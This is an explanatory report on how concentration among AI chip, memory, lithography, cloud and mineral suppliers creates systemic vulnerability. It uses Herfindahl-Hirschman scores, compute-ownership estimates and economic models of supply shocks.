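# Concentration of AI compute, chips and cloud platforms as a source of systemic vulnerability

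## What does AI depend on, and what makes a dependence a systemic vulnerability?

Artificial intelligence runs on physical equipment, and a small number of companies supply most of it. One Taiwanese manufacturer produces nearly all the advanced chips that train and run AI models, and one Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest features on those chips. Three American companies hold well over half of the world market for cloud computing, the rented servers on which most AI developers train their models and serve their users. This division of labour has made computing cheaper every year, but it also means that a fire, a software fault or a government order affecting one supplier can disrupt customers who have never heard of the company.

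Economists call a market with few suppliers concentrated. Regulators have begun to treat concentration as a source of systemic vulnerability, which means the exposure of a whole system to a failure or decision at one of its parts. But the number of suppliers alone does not determine whether a system is vulnerable.

### What one request uses

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The text goes first to an application, the program that provides the text box, manages the account and displays the reply. The company behind the application often has no AI model of its own, so the application passes the text on through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

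The API connects users to the model, a very large set of numbers that its developer set during training by running huge amounts of data through it. Answering a request, called inference, means applying those numbers to the new text. Inference usually runs in the data centres of a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud computing companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A hyperscaler groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which it designs to fail separately. Software called the control plane starts, stops and configures the machines and routes work to them. Fast network links inside the data centre join thousands of chips that work on one model together, while fibre lines and submarine cables connect the data centre to its users and to other data centres.

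AI computation takes place on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. The most common are Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from chips for video-game graphics, and Google makes its own kind, the TPU. One accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips next to the processor, supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging joins the two. In CoWoS, the version made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the processor and memory lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

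Nvidia designs its processors, and TSMC makes them. TSMC is a foundry, a company whose factories, or fabs, make chips that others design. Its fabs print the circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), points out that the two other large lithography companies, Nikon and Canon, have no working EUV machine.

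AI also depends on refined minerals. Wafers require silicon, and some chips require gallium, which refiners recover as a by-product of processing aluminium ore. The solar panels and wind turbines that generate some of the electricity contain copper. Almost every stage uses electricity, including refining, chip fabrication, and running and cooling data centres.

Some of these inputs affect users sooner than others when they fail. If the API, the cloud region or the power fails, the user sees an error within seconds. If a fab or an HBM plant fails, chatbots keep running that day because the accelerators already in data centres still work. The supply of new accelerators shrinks only after a delay. Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes the processor part of an AI chip roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The stoppage would still hurt developers, because they plan on growth. The computing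 capacity that the industry adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

Some organisations in AI supply each other, so a chain running from raw materials to users is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations. It defines an organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and downstream if it receives such inputs. Microsoft and OpenAI are both upstream and downstream of each other, because Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and sells it computing, while OpenAI supplies Microsoft with models.

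### Concentration, criticality and substitutability

Discussions of AI supply often conflate three properties that can vary independently. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulation between countries, lists them separately in its work on how financial firms rely on AI suppliers. *Concentration* is how few suppliers share a market. *Criticality* is whether output stops when the input is missing. *Substitutability* is how easily and quickly users can replace the input.

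Cobalt shows that a concentrated input need not be critical. China refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu 2026), an economist's study of the supply chain from models down to minerals. Many batteries contain cobalt, but lithium iron phosphate batteries do not, and their share of the electric-car battery market rose from about 10 percent in 2020 to more than 55 percent in 2025. If cobalt refining stopped, some battery makers would be in serious trouble, but data centres could still buy batteries. Whether an input is critical therefore depends on the output being considered, since cobalt is critical to certain battery chemistries but not to storing electricity.

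AI accelerators can't run without electricity, but no company or country dominates its supply. Akimitsu gives electricity no concentration score because the limits on it are physical and administrative. A new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from under two in 2008. However, Jackson and Hogg observe that energy networks can be natural monopolies at the local level. A particular building may therefore depend on one grid operator, even in a country with hundreds of electricity suppliers.

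Substitutability is harder to judge because it depends on who else uses the input. TSMC makes both the processor wafers and the packages for most accelerators. In 2024 and 2025, the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The rest went into phones, PCs and other products, so an AI company short of wafers could outbid a phone maker. Packaging and HBM go almost entirely into AI chips, so a company short of those had to wait for new capacity to be built. Being able to outbid other wafer buyers helps in a shortage, but it would not help much if TSMC's fabs stopped, because phone makers and AI companies would lose the same supply.

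The price of an input is not a guide to its importance either. Akimitsu shows this with a standard result about costs. An input's share of the cost of a chip is θ = px/C, where p is the input's price, x is the amount in each chip and C is the cost of making the chip. A small percentage rise in the input's price raises the cost of the chip by θ times that percentage. Suppose, for illustration, that gallium made up one thousandth of the cost of a chip. If its price rose tenfold, the chip would cost about 0.9 percent more, and few buyers would notice. The danger is losing the supply, because a design that needs gallium could not go into production without it at any price.

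HBM differs because it is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 it accounted for about two-thirds of the four designers' spending on chip components. A 10 percent rise in its price would therefore add 6 to 7 percent to their component costs, even if supplies did not run out.

### How a dependence fails

A *single point of failure* is a component whose loss is enough to stop a system. A law firm has one if its only AI tool calls one model through one API. A second model provider can serve as a backup, but not if both providers rent machines in the same cloud region, because an outage there would stop both services. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several components that people counted on to back each other up.

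Different AI models may depend on the same cloud provider or accelerator supplier, as Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. Buyers can easily miss this overlap. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which concerns financial firms in Britain, argues that no single firm can see how many others have built on the same few models, or correct the problem with its own controls, even though each may have chosen sensibly.

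A *cascade* is a failure that spreads from one component to another, unlike a common-cause failure, in which the same event hits them all. For example, if a large model provider has an outage, its customers' software may switch automatically to a rival. If the rival doesn't have enough machines for the extra demand, it can slow down and then fail too. Cascades can also spread more slowly through supply chains. If packaging stops, processors and memory stacks pile up unfinished, and cloud companies cannot deliver the capacity they have promised.

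A *chokepoint* is a step that many depend on, few control, and nobody can replace quickly. EUV lithography meets all three conditions, while cobalt and electricity each meet only two.

Cen and colleagues looked for chokepoints another way. They sorted organisations into clusters whose members share many of the same connections, then counted each organisation's links to other clusters. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia had the most. In computing hardware, Nvidia had 165 and AMD, in second place, had 48. The researchers infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these firms. That is plausible, but a count of links measures how widely a firm deals and is a poor guide to how hard it would be to replace. ASML is not in the top ten on any of their lists, perhaps partly because their search started from 36 model developers and so covered suppliers far from them less thoroughly.

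### Accident and threat

An earthquake that stops a fab and an order that forbids the fab to ship both leave the customer without chips, but only the order is deliberate. With accidents, the concern is resilience, meaning how much of the service survives and how soon the rest comes back. Somebody who controls the supply may also have *leverage*, the ability to win concessions by credibly threatening to withhold something the other side needs. The same dependence exposes the customer to both accidents and leverage, and a threat can succeed without being carried out.

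Governments can cut off supplies deliberately, as China did with gallium. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. An accident at the refineries would have affected buyers everywhere and lasted only until repairs were finished. A government can aim a ban at one country and offer to lift it in exchange for concessions.

Companies can also withhold chips or cloud services, though they seldom refuse outright. When chips are scarce, a chip maker or cloud provider decides whose orders to fill first, and Jackson and Hogg note that it may prioritize its own projects or preferred partners. A provider can also change its terms of service or suspend an account. Marciniak considers these powers a form of private government when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and the customer has no effective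 way to appeal.

Whether a second supplier counts as a backup depends on the danger. Two of the three HBM makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so having both as suppliers helps a buyer after a factory fire but much less under a Korean export ban. A government that wants to apply pressure can also target an input its opponent forgot to stockpile, whereas an accident is not aimed at weak points. Unlike accidents, though, such threats are limited by their consequences for the supplier, who loses sales and drives customers to look elsewhere.

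### Why there are so few suppliers

Specialisation created the dependence. As Cen and colleagues explain, a company that concentrates on one step gets better at it and loses the ability to do the others. Specialisation explains the number of layers, but the main reason each layer has so few firms is cost.

A leading-edge fab takes years to build, and a single tool inside it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Firms spend most of the money before the fab sells anything. If a hypothetical 20-billion-dollar fab makes a million wafers over its life, the fab adds 20,000 dollars to the cost of each wafer. If it makes only 200,000, it adds 100,000 dollars. A newcomer with a fifth of the orders cannot match the price, which is why, according to Jackson and Hogg, only very large firms can earn a satisfactory return. Research spending makes entry even harder. TSMC, ASML and Nvidia together spent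 almost 20 billion dollars on research in 2024.

Experience widens the gap, because the cost of each unit falls as a producer's total past output grows, an effect economists call *learning by doing*. Akimitsu applies the idea to mineral refining, where Chinese plants have two decades of practice and an established refiner can cut its prices until a newcomer gives up. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each abandoned gallium production when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. Geology had little to do with it, since Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina, the material from which gallium comes, but recover almost none of the gallium. This history is consistent with learning by doing, but cheap power or state support could also explain why those producers quit.

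A cloud also costs less to run per customer as it grows, because more customers share the cost of its buildings, networks and software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft began with large computing needs of their own and the money to meet them. Marciniak describes a loop that has since strengthened them, in which computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more data centres.

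Switching chip or cloud providers is expensive. Developers have written much of their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its own chips, so a rival chipmaker has to match Nvidia's hardware and also offset the cost of rewriting that software. Cloud customers face multi-year contracts, proprietary interfaces and fees for moving their data out.

Concentration can create a vulnerability even when no company has done anything wrong. Jackson and Hogg stress that concentration is not a problem in itself and that high profits can be a fair reward for research. That is a good answer to a charge of unfair competition, but the vulnerability remains. ASML earned its position by building a machine that no other company could build, so no other company could supply one if ASML stopped.

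Governments have also shaped this pattern. American defence and space agencies were among the first big buyers of integrated circuits, and state-backed industrial parks and research institutes supported Taiwan's chip industry. More recently, export controls have split the market. After the United States restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, the Chinese company developed its accelerators through a separate manufacturing chain. They made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Jackson and Hogg leave open whether such controls will produce new global competitors or only separate regional markets. A buyer in Europe or America would gain a second source only if the new producers sold abroad.

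## How concentrated is each layer?

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They take each supplier's share of the market in percent, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms has an HHI of 100. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. One firm with 40 percent of the market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 percent each add 400 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. A market that scores 2,500 is therefore as concentrated as one with four equal suppliers, however many it actually has.

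Only three companies produce high-bandwidth memory, so its concentration is easy to calculate. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), SK Hynix had 57 percent of sales in the last quarter of 2025, Samsung 22 percent and Micron 21 percent. The squares of these shares add up to 4,174 (3,249 + 484 + 441). Dividing 10,000 by that sum gives about 2.4, which means the market was as concentrated as one with 2.4 equally sized firms.

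The shares have since changed. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent, Samsung 33 percent and the third supplier 18 percent (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding), for an HHI of about 3,900. A year earlier the shares were 64, 15 and 21 percent, for an HHI of about 4,760. Small differences between scores mean little because the trackers revise their figures. Counterpoint Research first put SK Hynix at 62 percent and Samsung at 17 percent for that earlier quarter, which would have given an HHI of about 4,570. Samsung more than doubled its share in a year, which is real competition, but buyers still have the same three suppliers, and a market with three suppliers cannot score below 3,333.

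### One scale for every layer

Akimitsu calculates or collects the HHI for most layers of AI supply. The scores below are as of July 2026. The last column is 10,000 divided by the HHI.

| Layer | Shares counted by | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model usage | firm | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | firm | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
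| Chip design software | firm | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | firm | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | firm | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | country | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | firm | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, equivalent to 5.6 equal firms. Models and cloud fall below that threshold, and everything else in the table is above it. The threshold is a convention, and until 2023 it was 2,500, under which chip design software would not have counted as highly concentrated.

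For several other steps, Akimitsu reports only the largest share. One firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, and Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced processors. The accelerator share alone would put that market's HHI at 7,400 or more.

Sources often group small suppliers together as "others". Akimitsu counts them in the size of the market but doesn't square their combined share, in effect assuming that they are all tiny, so each score is a lower bound. This hardly matters in packaging, where the score would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200 even if a single company did all the work that TSMC does not. It could matter more in cloud computing, where companies outside the top three receive 37 percent of revenue.

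Each figure also carries one of four confidence grades. *Measured* figures come from a primary count or official statistics, as with gallium. *Derived* figures are calculated from measured ones. *Modeled* figures are documented estimates with stated assumptions. *Proxy* figures measure something else that should move with the quantity of interest. The figures for model usage and cloud, the two layers that look least concentrated, are both proxies.

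The figure of 1,150 for models is a proxy based on data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Its customers want to switch between models, so their habits probably make the market look more open than it is. The data also exclude people who use a chatbot directly, and OpenAI alone has around one billion users. Akimitsu warns that the data are a snapshot of one platform. The figure is therefore good evidence that developers who want a choice of models have one, but weak evidence of how evenly AI use is spread worldwide.

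The cloud score uses revenue, which includes storage, databases and ordinary web hosting. A company could earn a lot from these services while owning few accelerators, or it could have many accelerators that it doesn't rent out.

A market's HHI also depends on how broadly the market is defined. HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Counterpoint's market-share figures for all DRAM in the second quarter of 2026 give an HHI of about 2,750, well below that for HBM. The narrower market is the right one here because an accelerator designed for HBM can't use ordinary memory modules instead. Akimitsu defends the other narrow markets on the same grounds, arguing that EUV machines and refined gallium have few or no ready substitutes.

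A high HHI score doesn't prove that a supplier can raise prices. Akimitsu repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that a market may become concentrated because an efficient firm has won customers. The leader may also have little power if rivals can enter easily or if its customers are powerful. SK Hynix lost 14 points of market share in a year when the HHI stayed above 3,900.

### Firms and countries

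The gallium row shows concentration by country, while the other rows show it by firm. This exaggerates the contrast between the top and bottom of the table, because the same market is nearly always more concentrated by country than by firm.

The model layer is much more concentrated by country than by developer. If it consisted of six American and six Chinese developers of equal size, the HHI would be 833 by firm but 5,000 by country, because each country's six shares are added together before squaring. Akimitsu counts releases of frontier models (the most capable of their time) and puts the HHI by developer at around 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 equal developers. In the same year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models (48 percent) and American ones 68 (41 percent). Those two shares alone give an HHI by country of about 4,000. Akimitsu reports a country HHI of 5,539 for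 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, but the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released through July.

Usage on OpenRouter is similarly concentrated, but with a different leader. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 percent of activity, and American developers' models accounted for 33 percent. The squares of those shares add up to roughly 5,400.

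The score for memory also rises, from 4,174 to 6,682, because counting SK Hynix and Samsung together gives South Korea 79 percent of HBM in late 2025 and the United States 21 percent. The scores by country are about 5,400 for model usage, 6,700 for memory and 9,800 for gallium. Concentration still rises towards the raw materials, as Akimitsu argues, but much less steeply than when the scores ran from 1,150 to 9,800.

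The count by firm is the better guide to accidents that stop one company, and the count by country to export bans.

Akimitsu finds that concentration rises from reserves to mining to processing for every mineral with data on all three stages. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves, mines 78 percent of the graphite and processes 93 percent. Graphite's concentration scores are 1,833 for reserves, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. Copper is much less concentrated but follows the same pattern, with scores of 745, 1,206 and 2,584. Deposits in many countries therefore don't guarantee a second supplier, because the ore may still have to go through refineries in one country.

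### Counting relationships instead of sales

Market shares show how large a supplier is but not whom it supplies. Cen and colleagues tried to show this with a map of AI organisations. For each month from November 2022 to October 2026, their software searched Google for the names of 36 model developers together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "acquisition", and downloaded the results. A language model processed each page twice. It listed pairs of connected organisations, classified each connection by type, such as an investment or a supply of goods or services, and recorded its direction and the supporting passage.

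The researchers then checked 50 of these relationships by hand. They confirmed 45, could not check four because the source was no longer accessible, and found one error, a deal listed as proposed that the companies had already concluded. This tested whether the listed relationships are real, but not how many are missing. The searches were in English from San Francisco, and they could not find private contracts, which leave no public page.

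Cen and colleagues calculated concentration scores (HHI) by treating each company's share of the relationships as if it were a market share. They also calculated the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if all companies have the same number of relationships to 1 if one company has them all. The table gives their HHI on the 10,000-point scale and adds the two organisations with the most links to other clusters.

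| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | HHI | Equal-sized equivalents | Most links to other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 540 | 18.4 | Nvidia 165, AMD 48 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 260 | 38.2 | Google 67, OpenAI 40 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 360 | 27.6 | OpenAI 213, Google 177 |

Hardware is the most concentrated part on both measures, which agrees with Akimitsu. But its HHI is only 540, compared with 8,100 for packaging, because of what the researchers counted. They counted relationships, so a small pilot project counts as much as a contract worth billions. The hardware category also combines chip designers, foundries and server makers, which do different jobs and couldn't replace each other. And because every relationship has two parties, even a monopolist that sold to hundreds of customers would hold only half of the total, giving an HHI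 near 2,500 instead of 10,000. The scores can help to compare parts of this network with each other, but it makes no sense to compare them with the 1,800 threshold.

The choice of the 36 names also affects the result. The list included Nvidia but not AMD, so the software searched for Nvidia's deals every month and found AMD's only when they involved a name on the list or appeared on a page about one. Some of Nvidia's lead must come from this. TSMC, also absent from the list, has 27 links to other clusters, fewer than Amazon, although most accelerators pass through its factories.

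Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict here. The Gini coefficient has risen since the end of 2023, but so has the number of equal-sized equivalents, which means that the HHI has fallen. This can happen when many small firms enter a market. For example, four equal firms have a Gini of 0 and an HHI of 2,500. If 96 tiny firms enter and together win 10 percent of the market, the Gini rises to 0.86 because most firms are now tiny, while the HHI falls to about 2,030 because the four large firms have lost share. Buyers then have slightly more choice than before. The rise in the Gini may simply reflect the many small companies that have entered AI, so it is weak evidence that users have become more dependent on the largest ones.

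Which company is most central in the data depends on the measure. Google ranks first by *degree*, the number of connections, with 1,345, and by *betweenness*, which counts how often a company lies on the shortest path between two others. That fits a company that sells cloud services, develops models, designs chips and invests in start-ups. OpenAI ranks first by *PageRank*, which gives more weight to connections with well-connected organisations. Nvidia has the most organisations within two steps downstream, presumably because it supplies cloud companies that supply thousands of others.

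A fifth measure, SpringRank, orders organisations so that as many links as possible point from suppliers at the top to customers at the bottom. When the researchers applied it to links in which one organisation supplies another, TSMC came first. This is the most useful of the five rankings for finding hidden dependence, because it highlights a company that few AI users deal with. But a high rank does not mean that a company is hard to replace. Groq, a chip company, and Crusoe, a data-centre company, came second and third, and their customers have many alternatives.

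### Who owns the AI compute?

Ownership of accelerators is a better guide to the AI part of the cloud than total cloud revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100s, while Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. Epoch AI separately calculated that the five companies' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent.

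To compare chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022. This ignores differences in memory and software that can matter as much as speed. Epoch AI also has to infer most purchases. For instance, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending.

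The ownership figures also cast doubt on the 86 percent share for one accelerator supplier, at least as a share of the chips in use. Google's own TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100 equivalents out of a world total of about 20 million, or about a fifth, which leaves at most about four-fifths for any other designer. A share of chip sales may leave out many of the chips a company designs for its own data centres.

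These estimates allow a rough HHI for ownership. Google's 25 percent contributes 625 points. The other four companies' combined 46 percent adds 529 points if they own equal amounts, and 1,066 if one matches Google and another owns the rest. The total is therefore between about 1,150 and 1,700 if the remaining owners are all small. The cloud score of 1,410 is near the middle of that range, so the layer stays below the 1,800 line whether it is measured by accelerators or revenue.

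It does change what a customer can expect to find. Meta has no cloud division, so its accelerators are not normally for rent. Google, Microsoft and Amazon use part of theirs for their own models and products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading AI developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned the chips:

| Developer | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
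|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to about 30 percent of the world total, so most accelerators were used for other work, such as choosing advertisements or serving other cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the compute they used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

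Customers of this size have far fewer options than an HHI of 1,410 suggests. All owners other than the five big American ones had less than 6 million H100 equivalents combined, including about a million in China. Anthropic would have needed a fifth of that total to replace what it was renting. A start-up that uses a hundred accelerators can choose among dozens of clouds, but a leading AI developer that loses a provider has only a few others large enough to replace it, and they may have already committed their capacity to other customers.

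The estimates are already going out of date. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), using Epoch AI's data for July 2026, reports that more than 60 large data centres in operation or under construction represent about 12 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of around 44 million, more than double the figure for the end of 2025. The comparison is loose because the data centre figure includes unfinished sites, but it agrees fairly well with the growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022 that Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A few very large purchases in 2026 could have changed the owners' shares considerably. SpaceX has begun renting out computing power to customers including Anthropic and Google.

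Compute is as concentrated by country as the models that run on it. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Those two shares alone give an HHI of nearly 5,300. China's share is higher than the 5 percent that its companies own, but the two estimates use different methods and periods. The country estimate relies on customs records and counts chips by where they ended up, while the ownership estimate counts them by the buyer's nationality and leaves out smuggled ones. By either estimate, most of the world's AI compute is American, and a customer that spreads its work across Google, Microsoft and Amazon still depends on companies subject to the same government.

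## When does the loss of one supplier stop everyone else?

How much customers would lose without a supplier depends on how well they can manage without its product, and for how long. The supplier's market share does not measure either of these.

### Price and availability

Buyers can suffer when an input becomes expensive or runs out. As the gallium example showed, a price rise matters only in proportion to the input's share of the product's cost, θ. If that share is 0.1 percent, a tenfold price rise adds less than 1 percent to the product's cost.

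The effect of a shortage depends on whether manufacturers can use something else. Suppose the supply of the same input halves. If other inputs can easily replace it, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, output varies with the quantity of the input raised to the power θ. With θ at 0.001, output falls by a factor of 0.5^0.001, a loss of about 0.07 percent. If the product needs the input in a fixed proportion, as a car needs four wheels, output falls by 50 percent, which economists call the Leontief case.

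Most inputs lie somewhere between these extremes. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how readily producers replace one input with another, and it is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and 0 for Leontief. If a fraction x of the supply remains, a standard formula gives output as a fraction of its former level, with the two extremes as limiting cases:

Y = [θx^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − θ]^(σ/(σ−1))

For an input worth 0.1 percent of cost, the formula gives these losses:

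| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if supply halves | Output lost if supply falls by 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 98% |
| 0 (Leontief) | 50% | 99% |

A manufacturer with an elasticity of 0.1 could survive losing half its supply but would nearly shut down if it lost almost all of it.

The elasticity also depends on how much time engineers have. Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate that a doubling of price would cut the heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43 percent, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.8. But those savings come from redesigning magnets to use less of the material, and a factory that runs out next week has no time to do that. Even a lasting price difference may not make manufacturers switch materials. The usual rule of thumb was that they would replace copper with aluminium once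 copper cost three times as much. Copper has cost more than three and a half times as much for most of the past five years, but they have not switched.

Akimitsu stresses the danger of losing the supply altogether. In a partial shortage, however, a buyer is protected if the material is a small share of its costs. A chip maker that spends 0.1 percent of its costs on gallium can pay many times the old price and outbid users for whom gallium is a major expense. This protection disappears if nobody has gallium to sell, or if a government forbids its producers to sell to the buyer's country.

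### When sales understate a supplier's importance

A similar question arises for a whole economy. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, under perfect competition, a small shock to one group of producers changes total output as follows:

percentage change in output = (producers' sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in their efficiency

If oil producers' sales equal 2 percent of GDP and they become 1 percent less efficient, total output falls by 0.02 percent. Nothing else about the economy affects this figure, including who buys the oil and what other fuels they could burn. Under perfect competition, buyers keep buying until one more barrel is worth no more to them than its price. The price therefore measures what the economy loses when there is one barrel fewer, whoever has to go without it.

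*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) explains that Hulten's theorem is only a first approximation. Applied to large shocks, the theorem leads to the odd conclusion that losing half of Walmart would do as much damage as losing half of the electricity industry, because their sales are similar shares of American GDP. In an oil shortage, for example, buyers first give up the uses they value least. As the shortage grows, they have to give up more valuable uses, and the price of the remaining oil climbs.

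Baqaee and Farhi therefore add a second term, which depends on how much the producers' share of sales changes. If the share rises when supply falls, the loss is larger than Hulten's formula predicts. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) illustrates this with the oil crises of the 1970s. Oil sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980, so a shock of a given size did about four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. The corrected formula in effect uses the average of the two shares, about 5 percent, instead of the original 2 percent. With more exact figures, Baqaee and Farhi calculate that the correction almost triples the estimated effect of the oil shocks on world output.

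Hulten's formula needs no correction in a Cobb-Douglas economy, where sales shares never change. At the Leontief extreme, where producers must use inputs in fixed proportions, the formula is uninformative even for small shocks if workers and equipment cannot move between producers.

Baqaee and Farhi find that even when inputs are needed in fixed proportions, the loss is much smaller if labour can move to the producer in trouble and make up for its lower efficiency. TSMC could do something like this in a shortage of AI processors by giving them production time planned for phone chips. Nobody could do the same for EUV machines, because only ASML has the workers and tools to build them.

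For very small inputs, even the corrected formula can greatly underestimate the loss of output. With an elasticity of 0.1 and a cost share of 0.1 percent, halving the supply reduces output by 4.5 percent. Hulten's formula predicts a loss of 0.07 percent, and the corrected one about 0.3 percent. Ranking AI's suppliers by sales would put gallium refiners near the bottom, and the correction would not move them up far.

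Hulten's theorem also assumes that production adjusts smoothly, but a supplier may disappear altogether. Baqaee, describing research with Burstein, Duprez and Farhi, reports that Belgian manufacturers' unit costs rose by around 0.3 percent for each 1 percent of suppliers they lost, and stayed higher. Costs would not have risen in a perfectly competitive market, where manufacturers could have bought the same thing elsewhere at the same price, so even ordinary suppliers are evidently a little hard to replace.

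### Why shocks to central suppliers do not average out

Economists long assumed that when individual firms have good or bad years for their own reasons, the effects cancel out across a large economy. If an economy consists of n equal firms whose output varies independently with a standard deviation of s percent, the standard deviation of total output is only s/√n percent. With 10,000 firms and a standard deviation of 10 percent for each, that is 0.1 percent.

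Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that this reasoning fails when many firms depend on a few suppliers. A bad year at a central supplier makes its product scarcer and more expensive for its customers, who pass the higher cost on to their own customers. In their model, the standard deviation of total output is

s × √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

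where each v is a firm's sales divided by GDP. The sum is calculated in the same way as the HHI, but it covers the whole economy instead of one market. Suppose that one of the 10,000 firms supplies all the others and has sales equal to 10 percent of GDP. Its own ups and downs move total output by 1 percent, ten times as much as those of all the other firms combined. Adding more small firms would not reduce that 1 percent.

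The argument fits Nvidia and TSMC, whose sales are large because so many other companies build on their products, but it does not fit gallium. Acemoglu and colleagues used a Cobb-Douglas economy, in which a supplier's sales measure its importance exactly and production stops only if the supply of an input falls to zero. Baqaee and Farhi explain why a small supplier of something irreplaceable is dangerous.

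### Evidence from natural disasters

Natural disasters can test these theories because a hurricane hits some suppliers and misses others for reasons unrelated to their business. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied 41 American disasters between 1980 and 2013 that each lasted less than 30 days and caused more than a billion dollars of damage. They could match suppliers with customers because listed American companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales.

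The study followed 2,051 customer firms and compared the sales growth of firms that had a supplier in a county hit by a disaster with the sales growth of other firms at the same time. It excluded supplier-customer pairs with headquarters less than 300 miles apart, since one storm might have struck both.

In the quarters after a disaster, sales growth fell by 3 to 4.5 percentage points at the suppliers and by 2 to 3 points at their customers. The suppliers accounted for only about 2.5 percent of their customers' costs. If cost share alone had determined the damage, the customers would have lost about 0.1 points (2.5 percent of 4.5). If they had needed every input in fixed proportions, they would have lost about as much as the suppliers did. The measured loss is much closer to the fixed-proportions prediction. Barrot and Sauvagnat think 2.5 percent is probably too low because the cost figure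 includes wages, but that could hardly explain a roughly twentyfold gap.

The losses were largest when the supplier was hard to replace. A disaster at a supplier in an industry that makes differentiated goods reduced customers' growth by 5 points. When the supplier's industry made standard goods, the effect was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap was smaller under two other measures of how hard a supplier was to replace. Customers lost 3.9 points of growth if the supplier spent heavily on research and 1.8 if it did not, and they lost 3.9 points if it held many patents and 2.0 if it did not.

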